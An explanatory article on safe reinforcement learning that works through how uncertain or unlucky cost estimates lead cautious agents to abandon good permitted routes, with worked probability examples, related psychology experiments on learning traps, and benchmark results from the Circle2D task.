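# Uncertain cost estimates in reinforcement learning and the good options that a safe agent never tries

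## Costs, limits and two kinds of uncertainty

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Safe reinforcement learning adds a second number, the cost, which the environment assigns to unsafe or unwanted steps, and a limit on how much cost the agent may incur. The agent usually starts without knowing which steps have a cost and learns this by taking them. After one or two tries, its estimate of a step's cost can be far off.

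Suppose a cleaning robot works in an office building where a short corridor joins the two wings, and the robot is allowed to use it. On its first trip through, the robot bumps into a trolley and incurs a large cost. The corridor is clear on almost all other days, and over a year it would be the best permitted route by a wide margin. But the robot's only recorded visit includes a collision, so it takes the long way round from then on and never makes another visit that could correct the record. The long way round may then be a local optimum, a policy better than all slightly different ones. The route through the corridor is the global optimum, the best policy that the limit permits.

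### The cost limit and the price of cost

A state describes the agent's situation at one moment, which for the robot means its position, speed and sensor readings. An action is what the agent does next, and a policy is the rule that assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action. After every action, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward and a cost. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker, 2024) gives two everyday examples of steps that carry a cost: driving above a speed limit and entering a zone that a cleaning robot must avoid.

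Eitan Altman gave the problem its standard form, the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), in a book of 1999. Its publisher, Routledge, describes the subject as a single controller with several objectives, such as short delays and high throughput. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In symbols the agent has to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

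where π is the policy, J_R(π) the reward it collects on average over an episode (one run from start to finish), J_C(π) the cost it incurs on average, and d the cost limit. In the simulated running tasks that Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use, each step above a speed threshold costs 1, an episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, and d is 25. The limit applies to the total, so a policy may speed for 25 steps on average and still comply.

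Many algorithms fold the limit into the objective. They maximise J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), the Lagrangian of the problem, in which the multiplier λ works as a price on cost. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual rule for setting the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d)),

with η a small step size. While the policy exceeds the limit, λ rises; once the policy complies, λ falls again, at the lowest to zero. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, write the same trade-off for a single action a in a state s as Q_R(s, a) − λ(Q_C(s, a) − d). Here Q_R is the reward to expect from taking the action and following the policy afterwards, and Q_C is the cost to expect.

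An invented example shows how λ changes the robot's choice. Suppose the corridor brings a reward of 10 at a cost of 4, the detour brings a reward of 6 at a cost of 1, and the limit is 5, so both routes comply. The term λd is the same for both, so it doesn't affect the comparison. At λ = 1, the corridor scores 10 − 4 = 6 and the detour 6 − 1 = 5, so the robot takes the corridor. At λ = 2, the scores are 2 and 4, so it takes the detour. The robot switches to the detour when λ rises above 4/3. If it wrongly estimates the corridor's cost at 8, it switches at about 0.57 instead, and the corridor also appears to exceed the limit.

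A high penalty weight λ makes the agent safer in some tasks. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which concerns agents that learn from stored data, compares three ceilings on λ. In a simulated drone task, the final cost was 13.32 times the limit with a ceiling of 2, 0.23 times the limit with a ceiling of 5, and zero with a ceiling of 10. In tasks where cost was already low, the higher ceilings could reduce reward, and there was little cost left to remove. λ also lags behind the policy because its update rule adds up past violations. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) attributes the oscillation of cost during training and its overshoot past the limit to this rule.

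### What the agent has to learn about cost

Behind the phrase "cost estimate" stand three different objects, and an agent may be uncertain about any of them.

The immediate cost function gives the cost of a single step, such as whether bumping a trolley costs 1 or 10. The cost critic is a learned function that predicts cumulative cost, written Q_C in the formula above. After a step with cost c, training moves the critic's prediction towards c + γQ_C(s′, a′), where s′ and a′ are the next state and action and γ, a number just below 1, discounts later costs. The critic therefore learns partly from its own predictions, so an error in its prediction for the far end of the corridor can spread to its prediction for the entrance. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) point out in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that overestimates spread less,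 because the policy tends to avoid actions with large predicted costs. This limits the effect on other predictions but leaves the overestimate itself uncorrected.

The dynamics are the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next. An agent may know the exact cost of every collision and still not know how often the corridor leads to one. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) works through a case in which an action leads to one state with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 and to another with a probability between 0.2 and 0.4. Because the two must add up to 1, the first probability must be at least 0.6. If the second state had a cost of 100 and the first had none, the expected cost of the action would be between 20 and 40, and with a limit of 30 the agent could not tell whether the action complies.

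Some systems learn several of these objects at once. *SafeDreamer* (2023), an agent that plans inside a learned model of its world, has both a cost model and a cost critic, and uses a Lagrangian method to balance their errors. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) derives an upper bound on cumulative cost from the models of the environment's dynamics that fit the data so far. The bound falls as the agent gathers data.

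### Two kinds of uncertainty

Badings and colleagues use a car to separate two reasons why a prediction can fail. The same force, applied several times, produces a slightly different speed each time because of small effects that nobody can measure well enough. This is aleatoric uncertainty, randomness in the environment itself, and further trials do not remove it. The car's mass may also be known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms. This is epistemic uncertainty, a lack of data, and a better scale reduces it. The cleaning robot faces both in the corridor. Trolleys turn up at random, and the robot has made only one visit, which is far too few to estimate how often they do. More visits would improve that estimate, but the arrivals would still be random. According to *RACER* (2024), a study of fast driving with a robot car, epistemic uncertainty contributes more to catastrophic failures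 during training, while aleatoric uncertainty dominates once the policy has settled.

A common way to estimate epistemic uncertainty is to train an ensemble of critics separately on the same task and measure the spread of their predictions. *BCPPO* (2026), for instance, gives each cost critic its own random starting weights and its own random mask, which keeps or drops each training sample. The critics come to similar predictions where data are plentiful and diverge where data are scarce. *Diverse Projection Ensembles for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains the intuition that when data are scarce, many different functions fit the observations equally well.

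To capture aleatoric uncertainty, a critic learns the whole distribution of possible totals instead of only their average. It usually does this by predicting quantiles, values that a given share of outcomes stays below. In *Ensemble Quantile Networks*, Hoel, Wolff and Laine (2021) used an ensemble in which every member learns a distribution, and applied it to simulated driving. In *Uncertainty Prioritized Experience Replay*, Carrasco-Davis, Lee and colleagues (2025) described how the total variance of such an ensemble splits into an epistemic and an aleatoric part. Suppose that one critic predicts costs of 0 and 10 for a good and a bad crossing of the corridor, and another predicts 4 and 14. At each quantile, the two predictions lie 2 away from their average, so the epistemic variance is 4. The averaged distribution is 2 and 12, so the aleatoric variance is 25. The variance of all four predictions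 is 29, the sum of the two parts.

In practice, ordinary ensemble estimates usually contain both kinds of uncertainty, according to *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023). *Disentangling Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that a finite ensemble is not guaranteed to give a meaningful estimate for extreme inputs, where an agent has the least data. Critics can also make similar errors, in which case their spread is small and the errors go unnoticed.

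### The worst outcomes

A policy can have a low average cost and still occasionally incur a very high one. Tetteh and Fleming give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its mean cost is 10, which is within a limit of 25. The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over a given fraction of the worst outcomes. For the worst tenth of these episodes it is 100, four times the limit. For the worst half it is 20, which is within the limit, because that half includes forty episodes with no cost. A designer who constrains CVaR instead of the mean therefore also has to choose the fraction, and a smaller fraction makes the agent more cautious.

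The gap between mean and tail also appears in practice. Tetteh and Fleming tested constrained policy optimization (CPO), a standard algorithm that limits expected cost, on a simulated navigation task with a cost limit of 25. The mean cost was 19, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. The CPO policies also earned little reward, averaging 2.9, compared with roughly 25 for three other algorithms whose mean cost exceeded the limit.

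In principle, CVaR concerns aleatoric uncertainty, since it describes how outcomes vary under a known distribution. But an agent has only a learned distribution, and *RACER*'s analysis suggests that a CVaR computed from an ensemble also rises when the members disagree. A risk-averse agent may then avoid the corridor because it has rarely been there, even if the corridor is quite predictable.

### Optimistic and pessimistic estimates

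Once an agent has a measure of its epistemic uncertainty, it can lean either way. With μ for the mean prediction of the ensemble and σ for its spread (the standard deviation across critics),

optimistic cost estimate = μ − βσ

pessimistic cost estimate = μ + βσ

where β is a number that the designer chooses. Suppose two critics predict costs of 18 and 38 for the corridor. The mean is 28 and the spread is 10. With β = 1 the optimistic estimate is 18 and the pessimistic one 38. Under a limit of 25, the robot would try the corridor on the optimistic estimate and stay out on the other two.

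Pessimism about cost protects against a prediction that is too low by chance. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a crude form of pessimism, taking the largest prediction in the ensemble so that a single critic's underestimate cannot make an action pass as safe. Optimism helps collect the missing data. *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues, 2025) therefore keeps two policies separate. An exploration policy, which only gathers experience, acts on the optimistic estimate, while the policy that the agent is learning does not receive the optimism bonus.

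Exploration of this kind can incur real costs. Li and colleagues note that the method of McCarthy and colleagues does not enforce the cost limit while it collects data. Their own method shortens an exploratory step when the predicted mean cost would exceed the limit. This safeguard relies on the same cost estimates that exploration is meant to improve. Li and colleagues concede that it works only to the extent that the cost critic is accurate, and that it does not control the cost effectively early in training, when data are scarce.

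### Why the data run out where they matter

Unlike in most of statistics, a reinforcement-learning agent collects its own data, and its current estimates determine where it explores. *Query The Agent* (2022) shows the effect in a maze, where the critics' errors were larger far from the starting point, in places that the agent had visited less often and trained on less. In a safe agent, the cost estimates reduce the data further, because the agent avoids anything with a high estimated cost.

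How long old data stay in use depends on the algorithm. On-policy methods learn only from data the current policy has just collected. Off-policy methods also learn from experience that other policies produced, such as earlier versions of the agent or a separate exploration policy, and so need fewer trials. Li and colleagues add that on-policy learning applies the cost limit to both data collection and the final policy, because the same policy is used for both, whereas off-policy learning has no such link. Stored experience can also be rebalanced to give rare costs more weight. In one experiment, Tetteh and Fleming drew about a quarter of each training batch from the tenth of stored steps with the highest cost. However, replaying the robot's collision many times adds no new data about the corridor.

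Cost critics can also underestimate cost. Gao and colleagues compared predicted costs with true costs averaged over 1,000 episodes, for CPO and for the method of Stooke and colleagues, and found that both consistently underestimated cost during training. They attribute this to the search for low cost, because an algorithm that looks for the smallest of many noisy predictions tends to pick one that is too small. However, the true costs are those of the current policy, so the comparison gives little information about routes that the policy has dropped.

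Rare costs make both underestimates and overestimates likely. Suppose a passage has a cost of 100 on one crossing in a hundred and no cost otherwise, so its true average is 1. After 20 crossings, there is about an 82 per cent chance that the robot has incurred no cost, in which case its observed average is 0. If it has incurred the cost even once, its average is at least 5, so its estimate is wrong in either case. A robot with an average of 0 will keep crossing and eventually incur the cost. If the limit is 4, a robot with an average of 5 or more will treat the passage as forbidden and have no reason to cross it again.

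## A worked example of how one bad sample ends the sampling

A robot can reject a good route even when the costs are mild and its records are accurate, and this example shows how often. Every day the cleaning robot chooses between the detour, which brings a reward of 6, and the corridor, which brings 10, as before. The detour still costs 1, but the corridor now costs 4 with probability 0.9 and 9 with probability 0.1, so its mean cost is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 9 = 4.5. The limit is an average of 5 per trip, so the corridor complies and is the better route. At the start, the robot knows only that a trip through the corridor costs between 0 and 10.

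### Leaving when the average is too high

The simplest rule is to use the corridor until its average cost so far exceeds 5, and then always take the detour. Under this running-average rule, a single cost of 9 on any of the first four trips makes the agent abandon the corridor permanently.

| Costs so far | Average | Probability of leaving at this point |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 0.1 |
| 4, 9 | 6.5 | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |
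| 4, 4, 9 | 5.67 | 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.081 |
| 4, 4, 4, 9 | 5.25 | 0.9³ × 0.1 = 0.0729 |

These add up to 0.3439. If the first 9 comes on the fifth trip, the average is exactly 5 and the robot stays, though another 9 on the sixth would make it leave. After that, it leaves only if several 9s come close together.

The running total is the sum of each trip's cost minus the limit. A cost of 4 adds −1 and a cost of 9 adds +4, and the robot leaves as soon as the total rises above 0. On average, the total changes by 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 4 = −0.5 per trip, so it tends to fall.

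If a robot ignores the rule and uses the corridor for ever, its total sinks without end. Because the total falls by only 1 at a time, it passes through every whole number on the way down. Over 1,000 trips it sinks by about 500, so about 500 of those trips take it below some whole number for the last time, and each trip has a probability of 0.5 of doing so. For this to happen, the trip must cost 4, which has probability 0.9, and the total must never again rise above its new level. If p is the probability that it never does, then 0.9p = 0.5 and p = 0.5/0.9 = 5/9. A robot that follows the rule and starts at 0 stays in the corridor for good if its total never rises above 0, which also has probability 5/9. The probability that it leaves is therefore 4/9, or about 44 per cent.

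A walk is "skip-free" in a direction if it moves that way only by single steps, and *Persistence of sums of correlated increments and clustering in cellular automata* (2017) cites a general theorem on when such walks first reach a given level. Single steps aren't needed for the less exact conclusion that some robots always survive. *Left-continuous random walk on ℤ and the parity of its hitting times* (2024) gives a short proof that any walk with independent steps and an average drift away from a line has some chance of never crossing it.

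More than three quarters of the departures come in the first four trips, when the average is least reliable. If the robot had to make 100 trips before judging the corridor, an average above 5 would require at least 21 trips with a cost of 9. The probability of that is about 0.0008. The corridor is easy to judge from 100 trips, but under the running-average rule many robots leave before making that many.

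Learning algorithms often move the old estimate a fixed fraction α, the learning rate, towards each new cost instead of taking a true average. If the estimate is 4, a single cost of 9 raises it to 4 + 5α, which is above the limit whenever α is larger than 0.2. A smaller α requires several 9s in close succession, but such a run will occur over an unlimited number of trips. With any fixed learning rate, the robot is therefore certain to leave the corridor eventually, although for a very small α this may take far longer than its working life. *A study of first-passage time minimization via Q-learning in heated gridworlds* (2021) reports a related effect in simulated agents that could reach a target by a predictable route or through a region with random disturbances. The route the successful agents chose depended on their learning rate, and a rate that fell over time led them to stay with the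 noisy region.

### Waiting for proof that the route complies

A more careful designer might let the robot enter only if a pessimistic cost estimate is within the limit. Before the first trip, the mean cost is known only to lie between 0 and 10. The pessimistic estimate is therefore 10, so the robot does not enter, collects no data, and has the same estimate the next day. It never enters, and the probability of losing the good route rises from 4/9 to 1.

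Data from elsewhere, such as a log kept by another robot, could break the deadlock, but it would take a lot. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages of independent quantities with a known range, gives the margin. For costs between 0 and 10, the probability that the average of n trips misses the true mean by more than m in one chosen direction is at most exp(−2nm²/100). Setting this to 5 per cent gives

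m = 10 × √(ln 20 / (2n)) ≈ 12.2/√n.

Even a log in which every trip has a cost of 4 would need 150 entries before the pessimistic estimate fell to 5. A typical log, with an average cost of 4.5, would need about 600. Some methods derive pessimistic estimates for unvisited places from known points nearby, which lets an agent try those places.

### Staying until proof that it does not

Under the optimistic rule, the robot keeps using the corridor unless the average cost minus the margin exceeds 5. A cost of 9 on the first trip no longer makes it leave, because 9 − 12.2 = −3.2, which is below 5. The earliest it can leave is after ten 9s in a row, and the probability that it ever leaves is below one in 100,000.

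The drawback appears on a route whose average cost does exceed the limit. Suppose a trip costs 4 with probability 0.7 and 9 with probability 0.3, for a mean of 5.5. The running average settles near 5.5, and the robot leaves once the margin has shrunk to 0.5, which takes about 600 trips. Each trip exceeds the limit by 0.5 on average, so the robot incurs about 300 units of excess cost before leaving. Under the running-average rule, it would have left after about six trips, with an excess of about 3.

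| Rule | Corridor (mean 4.5, complies) | Other route (mean 5.5, does not comply) |
|---|---|---|
| Running average | Robot leaves for good with probability 4/9 | Robot leaves after about 6 trips, excess cost about 3 |
| Pessimistic | Robot never enters | Robot never enters |
| Optimistic, 95% margin | Robot leaves with probability below 1 in 100,000 | Robot leaves after about 600 trips, excess cost about 300 |

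The robot incurs the 300 units of excess cost only once, but if it wrongly gives up the corridor, it loses 4 units of reward on every later trip. Which matters more depends on how long the robot will work, how likely a new route is to comply and how much harm a unit of cost represents. The information gained can justify 300 units of excess if they represent a scratched skirting board, but not if they represent injuries.

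The number of trips and the excess are high partly because Hoeffding's bound allows for the most variable costs possible between 0 and 10. The costs on the bad route have a standard deviation of only about 2.3. If the robot knew this and used the normal approximation, about 57 trips and 28 units of excess would be enough.

Repeated checking makes the problem worse. The 95 per cent figure holds for an average checked once, after a number of trips fixed in advance, but the robot checks after every trip, and each check is another chance of a false alarm. On a route exactly at the limit, a false alarm is bound to come eventually. This follows from the law of the iterated logarithm, a theorem on how far averages stray over an unlimited run. *Nonparametric iterated-logarithm extensions of the sequential generalized likelihood ratio test* (2020) concludes more generally that a bound for a fixed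 number of trials does not carry over to all trials at once.

One remedy, from *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026), is to apply Hoeffding's bound at every n and divide the permitted failure probability among them. The guarantee then holds even if the agent uses the data to decide when to stop. For the robot, the designer could allow a failure probability of 0.05/(n(n + 1)) at trip n, which adds up to 0.05 over all trips. This widens the margin, so the robot needs about 3,900 trips instead of 600 to expose the bad route, and the excess cost rises from 300 units to about 1,950.

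*Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018) describes a better construction called "peeling", which divides the trials into ever longer blocks and allots the failure probability block by block. Another, in *On Confidence Sequences for Bounded Random Processes via Universal Gambling Strategies* (2022), gives a margin that exceeds an ideal Hoeffding-type margin by a term of order √(log t / t) after t trials, which vanishes as t grows. No method can remove the extra width entirely. *Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) notes that a margin valid at all times cannot shrink faster than √(log log t / t), and that a margin that is tighter late on must be looser early on. For an agent that incurs a cost on each trial, the early margin matters most. If the designer knows roughly how many trips the robot will make, the margin can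 stay close to the fixed-n value over that range.

### Which errors the data correct

A robot corrects a cost estimate that is too low because it keeps taking the route, but it avoids a route whose estimate is too high and so never corrects the error. If it samples a cost of 4 on the bad route, it goes back and records the 9s. If it samples a 9 in the corridor, it doesn't return, and a year later that 9 is still its only sample there.

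Jerker Denrell and James March, two organisation theorists, named this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove lid once and then avoids cold ones too. In *Adaptation as Information Restriction* (2001), they proposed that a learner that repeats what has worked will look cautious because of the way it learns. This could explain why firms and people often look averse to risk and resistant to change, which is usually put down to cautious characters or cultures. The running-average robot fits this account well, because it is not programmed to avoid risk, yet it ends up on the predictable route in four cases out of nine.

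Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* shows that the bias remains even if the learner keeps sampling an option, but less often when it looks worse. It also shows that most Bayesian learners, who update their beliefs by the rules of probability, underestimate the value of an alternative. Having the robot look into the corridor now and then will therefore reduce the bias but shouldn't be expected to remove it.

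The same bias affects anyone who reads the robot's records afterwards. After two days, the running-average rule leaves a recorded average of 9 with probability 0.1, 6.5 with probability 0.09 and 4 with probability 0.81. The expected record is 4.725, although the true mean is 4.5. The bias grows over time, because the averages of robots that keep using the corridor converge on 4.5, while those of the others stay above 5 forever. The expected final record is between 5.3 and 5.4. Even though every entry is correct, a building manager who averaged the final records of a large fleet would conclude that the corridor breaks the limit.

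Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that this happens under general conditions. They study rewards, so their bias is downward, while the robot's is upward. They require that a higher average for an option never makes the procedure less likely to choose it, other things being equal. With more than two options, they also require that when the procedure passes over an option, that option's record does not influence which of the others it picks. Each option's sample average is then expected to be below its true mean, unless the number of times the procedure samples the option does not depend on its results.

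In the smallest example, two options each give a reward of 1 or 0. The procedure samples both once, then takes a third sample from the option with the higher reward, choosing the first option in a tie. If μ₁ and μ₂ are the true mean rewards, the bias of the first option's sample average is −½μ₁(1 − μ₁)μ₂. When both means are 0.5, the bias is −0.0625, so after three samples in total, the first option's estimated mean is 0.4375 on average instead of 0.5.

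In simulations with three options, Nie and colleagues compared a greedy procedure, which always picks the highest average, with lil' UCB, which corresponds to the robot's optimistic rule and adds a margin for scarce data to each average reward. Under lil' UCB, the bias of the best option soon approached zero. Under the greedy procedure, it levelled off before reaching zero because some runs had settled on a worse option. The inferior options could remain biased under both procedures. This matters little to an agent that only wants the best route, but it is a problem for someone who wants to know what every route costs. The same work includes a statistical method that corrects the averages afterwards, but this correction doesn't make the robot try the corridor again.

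### People in a learning trap

Psychologists have looked for the same pattern in people. Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *The limits of learning*, use the term "learning trap" for a stable false belief that forms even with extensive experience. In their task, the participant plays a beekeeper who decides whether to harvest honey from each cartoon bee or stay away. Harvesting from a friendly bee brings a small gain, and harvesting from a dangerous one brings a larger loss. Only bees with two particular visible features, such as spots and antennae, are dangerous. A participant who avoids all spotted bees never gets stung but also never learns that spotted bees without antennae are friendly.

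In *How does social learning affect stable false beliefs?* (Budiono, Hartley and Gureckis, 2024), about 20 per cent of participants learned the correct two-feature rule, while about 45 per cent settled on one feature. The atlas of replications from FORRT, an open-science group, lists a successful 2023 replication of the first experiment in *The limits of learning*, with a somewhat smaller effect (0.46 standard deviations, against 0.60 in the original).

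*The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) reports an earlier version of the experiment that isolates the cause. The 101 participants were split into a harvest-only group, who learned whether a bee was dangerous only if they harvested, and a full-feedback group, who learned it either way. Participants saw each of 16 kinds of bee four times and then took a test without feedback. The full-feedback group chose correctly on 81.5 per cent of test trials, against 71.5 per cent for the harvest-only group. The harvest-only group also thought that 35.8 per cent of hives held dangerous bees, when the true share was 25 per cent. The full-feedback group's estimate was 28.2 per cent, though the difference between the two groups' estimates was only marginally significant.

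Rich and Gureckis used a computer simulation of the task to test a simpler explanation for the bias, that less feedback alone causes it. One simulated learner received feedback only when it approached. Another received the same amount of feedback, but on randomly chosen trials. Only the first developed a lasting bias, so the bias depended on which trials came with feedback.

An early loss makes the trap more likely. In *Examining the Relationship Between Early Experience, Selective Attention, and the Formation of Learning Traps*, Liu, Newell and colleagues (2025) arranged the opening trials so that a single feature seemed to predict the first large losses. Among participants who saw feedback only when they approached, 42.7 per cent ended with a one-feature rule after this ordering, compared with 21.3 per cent after a random one. Among those who saw feedback on every trial, the figure was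 8 per cent or less in every condition.

More practice hardly helps. In one experiment by Budiono and colleagues, none of the 19 trapped participants who practised alone for a second round found the correct rule, while about a third of those who watched a partner follow the rule found it. Children seem to do better. *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults* found that preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults in a similar task and learned its structure better.

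These experiments match the corridor example less closely than they seem to. The bees are entirely predictable, so no participant had the robot's bad luck with a good option. Participants instead fell into the trap by drawing conclusions about one kind of bee from another. Rich and Gureckis note that the original version of the effect, with a single uncertain option, has been surprisingly hard to produce in the laboratory.

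### What neighbouring data change

So far, the robot has estimated the corridor's cost only from trips through that corridor. A learned cost critic also draws on similar states, which can make the estimate better or worse. Suppose the critic pools the corridor with a similar one next door, where nine trips have averaged 4.5. After a first cost of 9, the pooled average is (9 × 4.5 + 9)/10 = 4.95, and the robot stays. Even if the robot does leave, trips next door keep correcting the estimate. If the critic instead pools the corridor with a loading bay where nine trips have averaged 8, even a first cost of 4 gives (9 × 8 + 4)/10 = 7.6, and the robot gives up a good route after a good trip.

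Generalisation helps only if nearby places yield similar things, an assumption that *How generalization relates to the exploration-exploitation tradeoff* (2023) identifies in foraging animals. A beekeeper who avoids all spotted bees makes the same assumption about bees that look alike, and it is false in that case. When neural critics share an error, generalisation also leaves little margin for an optimistic estimate.

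A habit of exploring can also carry over. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026), a model first learned from examples when to switch from a default tool to a hammer, and was then trained on rewards for success. For a rule that rarely changed, the probability of choosing the hammer after two failures of the default was 56 per cent before the reward training and 77 per cent afterwards. When training succeeded, the model learned to try the other tool after the default failed, and it did so for all nine rules in the task, including in decisions where it had almost never tried the hammer. But the starting model switched only about as often as its examples did, and it learned the habit only if switching succeeded often enough during training.

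## The circle test, where cautious agents stop at a local optimum

In the cleaning robot example, both routes were known from the start. In most tasks, an agent has to find the better route first, and may take steps that carry a cost while searching. Eckel and colleagues built a small simulated task, Circle2D, to study this search.

### A disc with a corridor on the far side

The agent moves on a plane around a disc with a default radius of 10 units. The reward rises as the agent gets closer to the centre, but every step inside the disc has a cost of 1. The exception is a cost-free corridor, 5 units wide, that cuts into the disc on the left and contains the best permitted spot. The agent starts on the right, so it has to go around the disc to reach the corridor without cost.

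The task has four levels. On level 0 the disc is solid, and an agent that steps into it stays where it was but still incurs a cost of 1. On level 1 the disc has the same shape, but the agent can walk through it. Levels 2 and 3 add further cost-free cutouts to the disc, which let the agent get fairly close to the centre.

The shape makes the search hard even without the cutouts. Every point on the rim is equally far from the centre, so an agent that follows the rim from the far right to the far left walks about 31 units with no gain in reward until it reaches the corridor. Each cutout is a local optimum because the way out leads away from the centre, so an agent there has to give up reward before it can go on.

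### Five algorithms and one cost limit

Eckel and colleagues trained five algorithms for a million steps each, in 50-step episodes with a cost limit of 5. They trained each algorithm with three different seeds, the numbers that start the random-number generator.

Two of the algorithms, TRPO-Lag and CPO, are on-policy. TRPO-Lag combines the multiplier λ with trust region policy optimization, which keeps each change to the policy small. CPO builds the cost limit into the policy update. The other three extend soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random. SAC-Lag adds λ, SAC-LB uses a logarithmic penalty instead of λ, and WCSAC applies the limit to the CVaR of the worst half of cost outcomes instead of the mean cost.

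The penalty in SAC-LB comes from a log barrier, a function that grows without bound as a policy approaches the limit from the permitted side. *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes* (2023) uses a plain log barrier, so that successive policies approach the limit from within. But the logarithm has no value beyond the limit, and an untrained neural network may well start there. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function*, solve this by continuing the curve as a straight line:

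ψ(x) = −(1/μ) log(−x) if x ≤ −1/μ²

ψ(x) = μx − (1/μ) log(1/μ²) + 1/μ otherwise,

where μ is a constant that sets how steep the line is. For x they insert max(0, Q_C − d) − 1, which makes the penalty zero whenever the predicted cost is within the limit. Eckel and colleagues set μ to 3. With their limit of 5, a predicted cost of 5.5 brings a penalty of about 0.2, a predicted cost of 7 about 4.1, and a predicted cost of 9 about 10.1.

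Unlike λ, this penalty stays the same throughout training. In a simulated navigation task, Zhang and colleagues saw λ drop close to zero in many SAC-Lag runs because costly steps were rare, and the agent's performance then got worse. The journal version of their work, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Smoothed Log Barrier Function* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also uses the larger of two cost critics' predictions. This pessimistic estimate can make places the agent has hardly visited look more costly than they are.

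### Who reached the corridor

After training, Eckel and colleagues ran 100 test episodes. The table gives the return (the total reward of an episode) and the cost, both averaged over the three seeds.

| Algorithm | Level 0: return, cost | Level 1: return, cost | Level 2: return, cost | Level 3: return, cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | −21.32, 11.61 | −4.68, 9.39 | −4.23, 9.00 | −4.41, 9.00 |
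| CPO | −21.65, 19.58 | −25.28, 6.98 | −22.29, 4.94 | −19.22, 8.28 |
| SAC-Lag | −14.47, 0 | −13.70, 3.32 | −7.53, 6.32 | −14.10, 6.29 |
| SAC-LB | −15.76, 0 | −15.56, 0.50 | −14.15, 0 | −14.02, 0 |
| WCSAC | −19.04, 1.65 | −18.09, 0.33 | −11.56, 3.49 | −15.40, 0.01 |

The paper prints TRPO-Lag's return on level 1 as 4.68, but the minus sign is almost certainly missing, given the returns on levels 2 and 3. The best permitted policy has a return between −11 and −12, depending on the level and the starting point.

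On level 0, some runs of SAC-Lag and SAC-LB ended in the corridor. On level 1, only SAC-LB reached the corridor within the cost limit, and on levels 2 and 3 no algorithm did.

TRPO-Lag ignored the cost on levels 1 to 3. It went straight through the disc to the corridor, which took about nine costly steps. Its return was far higher than that of any permitted policy, but its cost was nearly twice the limit. WCSAC was usually too cautious. On level 1 it incurred almost no cost, but its return was well below the best permitted one, and Eckel and colleagues describe its policy as safe but very conservative. CPO explored the edge of the disc without settling in the corridor, and had the lowest return on every level.

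SAC-Lag's apparent success on level 1, with a cost below 5 and a better return than SAC-LB, probably comes from averaging seeds that behaved differently. If one run crossed the disc at a cost of about 10 and the other two incurred none, the average cost would be about 3.3. If the crossing earned about −4.7, as TRPO-Lag's did, the other two runs must have averaged about −18.2, almost exactly WCSAC's return. On this reading, one run broke the cost limit, two stopped early, and none reached the corridor within the limit.

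Eckel and colleagues confirm this kind of split for SAC-Lag and WCSAC on level 2, where some runs ignored the disc's cost and others settled in a cutout and incurred no cost. WCSAC's average return on that level, −11.56, is within the range of the best permitted policy, but none of its runs settled in the corridor within the limit.

SAC-LB's average return on level 1 is about 4 below the best permitted return. If the two figures use the same discounting of later rewards, at least one of its three runs probably missed the corridor or reached it slowly. On levels 2 and 3 it incurred no cost and earned about −14, so it lost only 2 or 3 units of return by giving up the search there. The cutouts give enough return that an agent can settle in them, and a designer who saw only the return and the cost might not notice that a better permitted spot exists.

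SAC-LB also did less well on other tasks. Eckel and colleagues tested the same five algorithms on three tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, a standard collection of simulated safety tasks, with a cost limit of 25. SAC-LB exceeded the limit on all three, with average costs of about 120, 65 and 369. On the collection's own circle task, only CPO stayed within the limit, with a cost of 13.23. Two of SAC-LB's designers, Baohe Zhang and Joschka Bödecker, also worked on Circle2D, and no other group appears to have published results on the task since 2024. It is not yet known how newer methods, such as the optimistic exploration of Li and colleagues, would do on Circle2D.

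### Why the agents stopped looking

Maps of where the agents went suggest that they had too little experience of the corridor. On level 1, TRPO-Lag's late trajectories all follow almost the same path, while those of SAC-LB are spread along the edge of the disc. Eckel and colleagues conclude that TRPO-Lag had stopped exploring and that WCSAC never explored effectively.

TRPO-Lag's settings support the first conclusion. Its λ starts at 0.001 and has a step size of 0.005. With a cost of 9 against a limit of 5, the usual update rule adds 0.005 × 4 = 0.02 each time. On level 2, crossing the disc scores better than SAC-LB's cost-free policy only while λ is below about 1.1, since (14.15 − 4.23)/9 ≈ 1.1. If the program applies the rule directly after every ten episodes, λ passes that value after about 55 of 2,000 updates. For the rest of training, the agent kept crossing although a cost-free policy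 would have scored better, and raising λ doesn't help much if the agent no longer tries anything else.

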